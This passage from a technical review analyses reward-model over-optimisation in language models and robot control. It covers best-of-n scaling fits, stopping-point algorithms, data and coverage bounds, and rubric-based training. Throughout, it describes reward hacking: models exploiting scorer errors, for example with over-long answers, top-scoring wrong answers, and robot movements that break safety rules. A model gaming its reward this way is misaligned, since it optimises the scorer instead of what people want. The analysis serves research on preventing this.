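| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Gold reward peaks when the top-scoring response is chosen from about 1,400 samples, but choosing from 64 gives 92% of that peak. Choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from 64. Gold reward declines slowly after the peak because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

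β fell smoothly as the number of reward model parameters increased. In the example, halving β to 0.1 would double the peak gold reward to 2.5 and move the peak from 1,400 samples to about 200 billion. A moderately better reward model can therefore move the peak beyond any practical best-of-n search. Training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at about 7.4 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They could use the same α for every size of reward model, so all the benefit of size appeared in β.

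Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss in gold reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against the trained reward model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. We therefore can't tell from a KL divergence of 10 nats how far a system has over-optimised unless we know which method produced it.

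Two further results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter base model started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model therefore didn't exploit the reward model's errors any faster, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in gold reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the training settings.

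Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't explain the fall, because with such errors expected quality keeps rising in proportion to the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selecting responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep favouring length after extra words stop helping. They reported seeing trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

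### When there is only one turning point

A curve that rises and then falls is much easier to manage than one that keeps changing direction, because a developer can look for the peak and stop there. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that best-of-n always behaves this simply. They work with percentiles, so the expected quality of the winner is the integral from the previous section,

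f(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at percentile u. Its rate of change with n is

f′(n) = ∫ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du.

Raising n shifts probability from responses below the percentile e^(−1/n) to responses above it, because the factor 1 + n·log u is negative below that point and positive above it. The point is at about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 98th for n = 64. More samples help as long as the responses gaining probability are better, on average, than those losing it.

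They prove that, for any true quality that is bounded and non-negative, f(n) only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. They call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose responses have a quality of 1 if their scores fall between the 80th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and a quality of 0 otherwise. The average quality of the highest-scoring of n responses is then 0.10 at n = 1, 0.26 at n = 5, 0.01 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof uses a classical result about how often an average can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with n, which the result doesn't allow.

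The conclusion does hold if quality rises with percentile up to some point and falls after it. Such a curve crosses any level at most twice, first going up and then coming down. The classical result then applies, and implies that f(n) can't cross that level more often than Q(u) does, or in the opposite order. So f(n) can't fall and then recover. This condition would fit a reward model that is informative about ordinary responses and misleading at the very top, but not one that ranks a few brilliant answers above a band of flawed ones.

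An example with an exact solution shows how much damage a small faulty region can do. Let Q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, so that quality rises until about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The integral gives

f(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+100),

which is 0.49 for a single response, peaks at 0.82 for n = 10, and is back to 0.49 at n = 100. The best of 100 is then no better than a response picked at random, even though the ranking is right over most of its range.

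For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues describe the same four shapes. Taking two samples instead of one helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. The result for very large n depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the upper tail. If both groups have normally distributed scores and incorrect answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

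n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers.

n* is a rough guide to where trouble starts, but the best place to stop can be much earlier. In the previous section's example, where correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, n* is about 260. If half of all answers are correct, the top-scoring answer's accuracy peaks at just over 70% with about 16 samples and falls to about 65% by 260.

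### Choosing where to stop

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, sets n at the single turning point. A developer first collects responses that have both a reward model score and a trusted measure of quality, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm converts the scores into percentiles, estimates f′(n) from the paired values, and finds the n at which f′(n) is zero, which would be 10 in the example above.

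The same procedure can tune two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ·score). The choice is almost uniform when λ is small and always the highest-scoring response when λ is very large. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses, equal to one plus a Poisson variable, and picks the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, its output distribution is almost the same as the exponentially tilted distribution from the first section, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats at the same average score.

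In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and scored them with a reward model. They defined true quality as equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. When this reversal covered the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the experimenters had built the decline in quality into the setup.

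The second experiment used trained reward models with 44 million parameters and a larger gold reward model called AlpacaRM. The training sets had 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or a quarter of the labels corrupted, and each reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold reward rose and then fell, and tuning n or λ avoided the fall. In others, the reward model's scores conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and the best choice was to use the base model unchanged.

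HedgeTune still requires judgements of high-scoring responses. To locate a turning point near n = 1,000, a developer needs trustworthy quality measurements for responses in about the top 0.1%, and ordinary comparison data lack such responses. HedgeTune also finds one setting for a whole collection of prompts, so the chosen n will be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

### The gold reward has an unreliable top too

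The gold reward model can give unusual responses the wrong score for the same reasons as the smaller models that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make it much larger than the models under test to simulate human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But the gold reward model is also limited in size, so its scores may be easier to imitate than human preferences.

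Gao and colleagues list the responses that a reward model with 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 is the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 is a remark about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is a sentence about potholes, and its gold reward of 0.55 is higher than the correct answer's.

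Errors of this kind could bias the curves in either direction. The smaller reward models are trained on the gold reward model's labels, so they will copy any preference it has that people don't share. A search that exploits this preference raises both scores, so the result looks like progress in the experiment. Quality as judged by people would then peak before the gold reward does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. But if the gold reward model gives good responses low scores because they are unusual, the measured decline is too steep. People could therefore notice a decline before or after the gold reward starts to fall.

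*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation relied on simulated preferences. Its own test was more realistic but had a similar weakness, because it used the language model GPT-4o in place of human judges.

### Declines that people and programs have confirmed

The clearest and oldest evidence from human judgements comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a series of models to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people's preferences fell increasingly below what the scores predicted, and eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. One of the over-optimised models, trained with reinforcement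 learning, had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the starting model, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of about 10 nats.

They also had people judge the top-scoring summary out of n, for n up to 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, when summaries were chosen by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when they were chosen by a reward model. How soon the highest scores become misleading therefore depends on the scorer. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study still preferred the best of 64.

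When a task has a known answer, responses can be checked without a judge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used these results as the baseline for a method that penalises unfamiliar responses.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
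|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

These declines are real losses of accuracy, since no gold reward is involved. With two small Skywork reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell. The collapse to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is surprising because many of its questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing should do better. Many of the winning responses may not have contained a usable answer.

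Average quality can fall while most top-scoring responses remain good. On GSM8K, the highest-scoring answer at n = 512 was still correct 71.5% of the time. The net loss was about 8 questions in every 100, but we can't tell from the average whether a few questions went badly wrong or many became slightly less reliable.

### The robot study

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of selection on robot control. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. At each step, the model generated between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements, and a scoring program picked the one with the best combination of predicted safety and progress. The tests ran in simulation, on 60 cases with ten attempts each, and measured whether the robot completed the task without breaking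 any safety rule.

The scorer was a physics simulator, not a reward model trained on comparisons. The researchers gave it one of three faults: errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. They could therefore compare each chosen movement's faulty score with its score from an accurate simulator.

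Results on some groups of tasks got clearly worse as n grew. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 10% to 18%. On a soda handover task with position errors, safe completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

These samples are small, and the researchers chose them because they show the effect most strongly. The first comparison uses 50 attempts at each n, where a difference of 12 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. The second uses ten attempts at each n. Over all 60 cases and all three faults, safe completion rose from 43.8% without selection to 47.0% at n = 75. An accurate scorer would have raised it to 49.8%, so the faults removed about half the benefit.

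The evidence on how the failures happen is stronger. For decisions where they had saved all 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues selected from only the first 5, then from more, each time ignoring candidates that the faulty scorer predicted to be unsafe. The number of chosen movements that looked safe to the scorer but broke a rule rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Some of this increase may have come from decisions in which none of the first 5 candidates looked safe, since the count at n = 5 left those out. But no filter that uses only the faulty predictions could have excluded the rule-breaking movements.

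In the same study, soft best-of-n at n = 75 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% in the over-responsive arm, from 48.7% to 53.0% in the under-responsive arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% in the arm with position errors. These results used the best of four settings for each fault. The best setting differed between faults, so a developer would need to know something about the scorer's errors to choose it.

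### Searches that show no decline

Average accuracy can keep rising to very large n, even with ordinary reward models. Yano and colleagues measured best-of-n accuracy on mathematics, formal proof and programming problems up to n = 8,192, and separately reported the cases in which they found over-optimisation.

| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Over-optimised cases, n = 32 | Over-optimised cases, n = 8,192 |
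|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

For all four reward models, the gains on other problems outweighed the losses. Choosing cases because they declined guarantees that the right-hand columns look bad, so those columns are weak evidence of how common such declines are. They do show that the average can rise even when the highest-scoring answer to some problems is almost always wrong. Each simulated search also drew from a fixed pool of 10,000 responses, so the results at n = 8,192 depend heavily on the few highest-scoring responses in each pool.

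In about 71% of the cases, correct answers had a higher average score but incorrect answers had a wider spread of scores, which is the paper's condition for an eventual decline in accuracy. Yet average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. Accuracy on many of these problems may start to decline only at larger n, or the normal distributions that the condition assumes may not fit the extreme scores well.

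*DMoERM* (2024) went further, to 60,000 samples. Its reward model combines several specialised networks. In a role-playing task, it showed no sign of over-optimisation beyond n = 8,000, whereas other ways of combining reward models did. The judge was a larger reward model the researchers had fine-tuned on data from the same task, so the two models may have shared errors that this test would not reveal. A flat curve at 60,000 samples would also fit Gao and colleagues' formula, since a small enough β puts the peak well beyond 10 nats.

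In other cases there is no decline, because selection never helped much. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scorers, one of which was the length of the answer, on five benchmarks with checkable answers and 32 responses per question. It compared choosing the highest-scoring response with always choosing the response in the same position, such as the seventh, using whichever position turned out best. The positions are arbitrary, so the second method is a random choice with some luck from picking the best position afterward. It still beat the highest-scoring response in 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark.

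## How far up the scale can a given amount of comparison data reach?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should allow a longer search before quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues confirmed this but found no clean formula for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, new comparisons helped. Four times as much data gave a clearly higher gold reward, but four passes through the same data gave the same gold reward as one.

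*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula from a simple model of selection and tests it on trained reward models.

### A ceiling on the gain

The model starts with a large pool of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the logistic function here). Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and only relevant responses can answer it. The data consist of M comparisons, and whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the gold rewards or which prompt will come later.

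The base model chooses among relevant responses with no knowledge of their quality, so its average gold reward is μ. A better-informed selector sees the comparisons and the prompt, and its average KL divergence from the base model is at most K nats. If Δ is the amount by which its average gold reward exceeds μ, then

Δ ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is limited by either the amount of search or the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, whichever is smaller. The proof derives a separate upper bound on the gain from each.

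The bound from K uses a general inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the base model R is normal, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2, and

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes the right-hand side and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This limit applies even to a selector with access to every gold reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same kind of bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the bound can be an equality when rewards are normal. The exponentially tilted distribution from the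 first section reaches the bound in that case if the scores equal the gold rewards.

The bound from M starts by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are relevant on average. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response, so every other response has an expected gold reward of μ. At best, then, a selector could know the exact gold rewards of the compared responses and take the best relevant one, or an uncompared response if all of those are below average. Call the resulting gain Z. It is the maximum of 0 and R − μ over the relevant compared responses, and the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. Therefore

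average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t completes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is roughly right by describing a method that gets near it. The method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and gives the full ranking of those responses. Choosing the top-ranked relevant response then gives a gain close to σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are large. If p stays fixed as M grows, this gain is at most about √2 times smaller than the ceiling. The same result holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each response ranked by its share of wins.

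### What ten times more data buys

Once K passes about log(pM), where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, a selector can still find higher scores, but the upper limit on quality stops rising. If one response in a hundred is relevant, p = 0.01.

| Comparisons (M) | K at which data become the limit | Best-of-n with that K | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | n ≈ 550 | 3.26σ |
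| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | n ≈ 5,400 | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | n ≈ 54,000 | 4.45σ |
| 10,000,000 | 12.2 nats | n ≈ 540,000 | 4.94σ |

Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 14%. Doubling it would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

Developers can't read a safe value of n from this table, because the ceiling and the guaranteed gain can be far apart. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the construction that compares every pair supports a budget of only about 1.5 nats, equivalent to picking the best of 11 responses, while the ceiling allows picking the best of 5,400.

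The formula also predicts a plateau, but the experiments in the previous section often found a decline. A reward model that gave each response its expected gold reward would score every uncompared response at μ, and longer searches would never make its choices worse. But trained networks give unfamiliar responses widely varying scores. If those scores were random, a long enough search would usually pick an unfamiliar response that happened to score high, and the average gold reward of its choices would fall back to μ.

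### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family as the gold reward. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, and the researchers split each set into 300 pairs. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts to increase M.

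They tested the results on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every reward model, they measured the gold reward of the best-of-n response at many values of n and recorded the highest average gain. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks, trying several functions f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for some of the best-of-n runs.

| Reward model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
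|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because those two functions have almost the same shape over this range. At the ten values of M used in the main case, a straight line in log M explains 99.8% of the variation in √(log M). The forecasts are also similar: going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add 30% of the rise seen so far under the √(log M) fit and 37% under the log M fit.

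A significance test found no difference between the two forms for the smallest reward model. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for both larger ones. In the noisy runs, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. Peak quality still grew slowly with M, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues suggest that with noisy labels, the predicted pattern takes more comparisons to appear. The noisy runs are good evidence that peak quality grows slowly even when a third of the labels are wrong, though they are poor evidence that the growth follows √(log M).

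The test has two other weaknesses. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so reward models trained for one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the rise may therefore come from longer training. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, so they don't test the more practical prediction that the best K grows with log M.

The gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed either. On four prompts the researchers examined, all the distributions had a longer tail on the low side. This skew matters less than the assumption that rewards are independent.

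### Generalisation breaks the model's main assumption

If the gold rewards had been independent, the experiment would have shown no gain. None of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons, so each would have had an expected gold reward of μ.

Even a selector choosing among the training responses would have gained little, because the pairs were isolated. The better of two independent responses averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the mean, and adding more isolated pairs would not raise this gain. The reward models must have learned features that different responses share. The theory represents this sharing only through p, a rough measure of how far comparisons for one prompt apply to another.

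Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a similar model and acknowledged that independent rewards rule out generalisation. They therefore added a version in which outcomes are grouped into cells. Outcomes in the same cell share a reward, and rewards are independent across cells. Grouping responses into kinds in the same way would make the √(log M) argument more realistic. M comparisons can cover at most 2M kinds of response, and a kind that nobody has compared still has average expected quality. Because kinds recur across comparisons, the pairs also link up into a ranking. The ceiling keeps the same form until the data cover every kind.

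Other shared features would remove the ceiling. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues assume that quality is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, and that the reward model weights these correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones. This is equivalent to the independent normal errors described earlier, so the quality of the best of n rises without limit as n grows, at a fraction 1/√(1 + v) of the ideal rate, where v is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. If v falls in proportion to 1/M, extra data soon add little. Selection achieves 71% of the ideal gain when v = 1, 95% with ten times as many comparisons, and 99.5% with a hundred times as many.

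The measured gains fit neither extreme. The reward models worked on new prompts, but they were still improving slowly after a 500-fold increase in data. A curve that approaches a fixed limit as a small power of M would look much the same over this range, though Aouad and colleagues didn't fit one. One reason to expect such a curve is that *WorldPM* (2025) found power laws in the test loss of preference models trained on up to 15 million comparisons. Increasing model size and data made these models better at spotting deceptive answers, but didn't consistently improve their results on tests of subjective preference.

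### Coverage: what the base model can supply

Comparisons help only if the base model sometimes produces the responses they favour. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the probability that the base model gives to high-quality responses, and argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how coverage and scoring errors jointly limit a search. They assume nothing about independence and take the reward model as given. For one prompt, quality lies between 0 and a maximum Q, and ε² is the mean squared difference between score and quality over the base model's responses. The question is how close best-of-n can come to some better distribution π*. They measure coverage by

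C = average of π*(y)/π0(y) over responses y drawn from π*,

where π0 is the base model. If π* consists of the best 1% of the base model's responses, in their original proportions, the ratio is always 100, so C = 100. A large C therefore means poor coverage.

When n is at least a constant multiple of C·log(Q/ε), best-of-n falls short of π* by no more than a constant times

Q·C·log(Q/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

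The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The right-hand term is the risk of over-optimisation. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it was under the base model, so the mean squared error among the responses it selects is at most n·ε².

Suppose Q = 1 and one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score, while every other score is correct. Then ε is 0.01, so the reward model looks excellent. A set of 100 responses contains at least one worthless response about 1% of the time, but a set of 10,000 does about 63% of the time.

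Best-of-n provably does well when π* makes no response more than C∞ times as likely as the base model does, for some moderate C∞. Setting n near C∞·log(Q/ε) then reduces the shortfall to about √(C∞·ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can guarantee a shortfall of less than a quarter of √(C·ε²) in the worst case, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible when C and C∞ are similar.

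Problems with right and wrong answers usually meet this condition. If the base model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, C and C∞ are both 50, and with ε = 0.01 the recommended n is about 230, up to a constant. For essays or proofs, some excellent responses may be far rarer than others, which can make C∞ very large even when C is small. Huang and colleagues construct such cases where even the best n leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while a better method could reduce it to order ε. At ε = 0.01, these shortfalls are roughly 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

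The experiments show how much the reward model matters when coverage stays the same. The base model was always Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the researchers took the best of 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
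| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The figures are changes in accuracy from the base model's. The loss on GSM8K is well outside the margin of error, but the loss on MMLU could be chance. Choosing from the same n answers, one reward model lowered accuracy and another raised it substantially.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that squared error depends on the unit of the scores, while best-of-n picks the same response whatever the unit. They measure the reward model by how often it misorders two ordinary responses, and the outcome by how often people would prefer the selected response to an ordinary one. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, even for open-ended tasks.

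Best-of-n sampling still deteriorates when n is too large. If a reward model gives its top scores to the worst 0.5% of responses and ranks the rest perfectly, it orders 99% of random pairs correctly, but the highest-scoring of 200 responses is one of the worst 63% of the time.

If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, the term √(n·ε²) stays constant when n grows in proportion to M, so these results also imply that the K a search can safely use grows with log M. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, found a similar limit for models with shared linear features. When all the comparisons come from the base model's responses, the number needed can grow exponentially with the distance to the target distribution, so going twice as far can mean squaring the number of comparisons. Sampling new pairs from the improved model doesn't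 remove this exponential growth, because each batch must still exceed a threshold that grows in the same way. Above the threshold, though, each new batch cuts the remaining error by a constant factor, whereas halving the error with pairs from the base model takes four times as many pairs.

Both arguments describe worst cases, in which the errors occur on responses so rare that the comparisons rarely include them. If the errors were spread evenly, as in the linear model of Yu and colleagues, quality would keep rising well past that budget.

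## Which scoring errors do the most harm in training?

Which responses a reward model gets wrong can therefore matter more than how many. *Chasing the Tail*, mentioned in the first section, claims that a reward model can guide training well by ranking the best responses correctly, even if it misjudges most of the others.

### How much the top counts

The argument rests on a theorem about the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning, the exponentially tilted version of the base model from the first section. Suppose the true quality of the base model's responses to a prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quality is then a percentile, and a trained model's average quality equals its win rate, the probability that one of its responses beats one from the base model. Suppose also that each score is a function f of quality, and that the scores too are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Errors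 then rearrange the responses without changing the set of scores. Under these assumptions, training multiplies the probability of a response with score u by

e^(u/β) / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1)),

and the trained model's win rate is

∫ f⁻¹(u)·e^(u/β) du / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. The KL divergence from the base model depends only on β, so we can compare reward models with different errors at the same divergence.

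At β = 0.1, each tenth of the scale gets about 2.7 times the weight of the tenth below it. Responses scoring in the top tenth make up 63% of the trained model's output, and those in the bottom half make up less than 1%. At β = 0.01, responses in the top hundredth make up 63%.

The formula gives the following win rates for four reward models. The base model's own win rate is 0.5.

| Reward model | Random pairs ordered correctly | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) | β = 0.001 (5.9 nats) |
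|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 100% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Reverses the bottom nine tenths | 19% | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Reverses the top tenth | 99% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Gives the worst 0.5% the highest scores | 99% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Reversing the ranking of the bottom nine tenths puts most pairs in the wrong order, yet at β = 0.01 the result is as good as with a perfect reward model. This is the paper's main point, and the formula supports it.

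Reversing the ranking of the top tenth of responses does less damage than the paper suggests when it says the win rate collapses. At β = 0.01 the win rate is 0.91 instead of 0.99. Stronger optimisation lowers it towards 0.90, because the highest score now goes to a response at the 90th percentile, which is still far better than the base model's average. If a reward model reverses the ranking of the top fraction c of responses, the win rate tends to 1 − c, so it falls to the base model's level of 0.5 only when the whole top half is reversed.

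The win rate collapses further only if poor responses are among those with the highest scores. In the previous section's example, the worst 0.5% of responses get the top scores. The win rate then falls to 0.60 at β = 0.01 and almost to zero at β = 0.001, although ranking accuracy is the same as when the top tenth is reversed. Yano and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in best-of-n, where wrong answers dominate the upper tail because their scores are widely spread.

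The theorem weights a response by its score, not its quality. Errors at the top therefore dominate if "the top" means high scores, but the responses with those scores may be the worst ones. The paper's test cases only reverse the order of responses within a group at the top or bottom, so apart from a complete reversal, they never give a terrible response an excellent score.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a related asymmetry for reward models that only accept or reject a response. With enough samples, best-of-n almost always finds a response that the reward model accepts, so the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of accepted responses that are right. Suppose 20% of responses are right, and the reward model accepts 70% of these and 5% of the wrong ones. The limit is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.04), or 78%. If the reward model accepted no wrong responses, the limit would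 be 100%, and rejecting 30% of the right ones would only make the search longer.

*Chasing the Tail* makes two assumptions that leave out important cases. It assumes that scores are evenly spread and so cannot exceed 1, which excludes heavy-tailed errors. It also assumes that the score is a function of quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. We can drop this second assumption without changing the weights by replacing f⁻¹(u) with Q(u), the average quality of responses at score percentile u. But the paper doesn't examine what happens when equally good responses get different scores, which is common in practice.

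### Rubrics that separate strong responses

To test their idea, the researchers needed scores that distinguish strong responses from each other, so they replaced the reward model with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt. A smaller model checked each response against its prompt's rubric, and the response's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

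GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubric from the prompt alone, then identified what distinguished two responses and revised the criteria. In the repeated version, the current rubric was used to score a pool of responses, and the two highest-scoring responses became the next pair. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 out of 20, but only one called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. The revised rubric accounted for the scan and a smaller difference, and the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

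The moderate pairs came from a small Gemini model, the strong pairs from a larger one, and the diverse pairs from 16 leading models. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

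| Pairs used to revise the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One moderate pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One strong pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four strong pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
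| Four strong, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Rubrics based on stronger pairs gave higher win rates in every domain. In longer runs on health and finance, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly when the rubrics were based on no pair or a single pair. With four diverse pairs, the decline came much later. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written criteria, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. This is a useful check because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so its biases could have raised the win rates.

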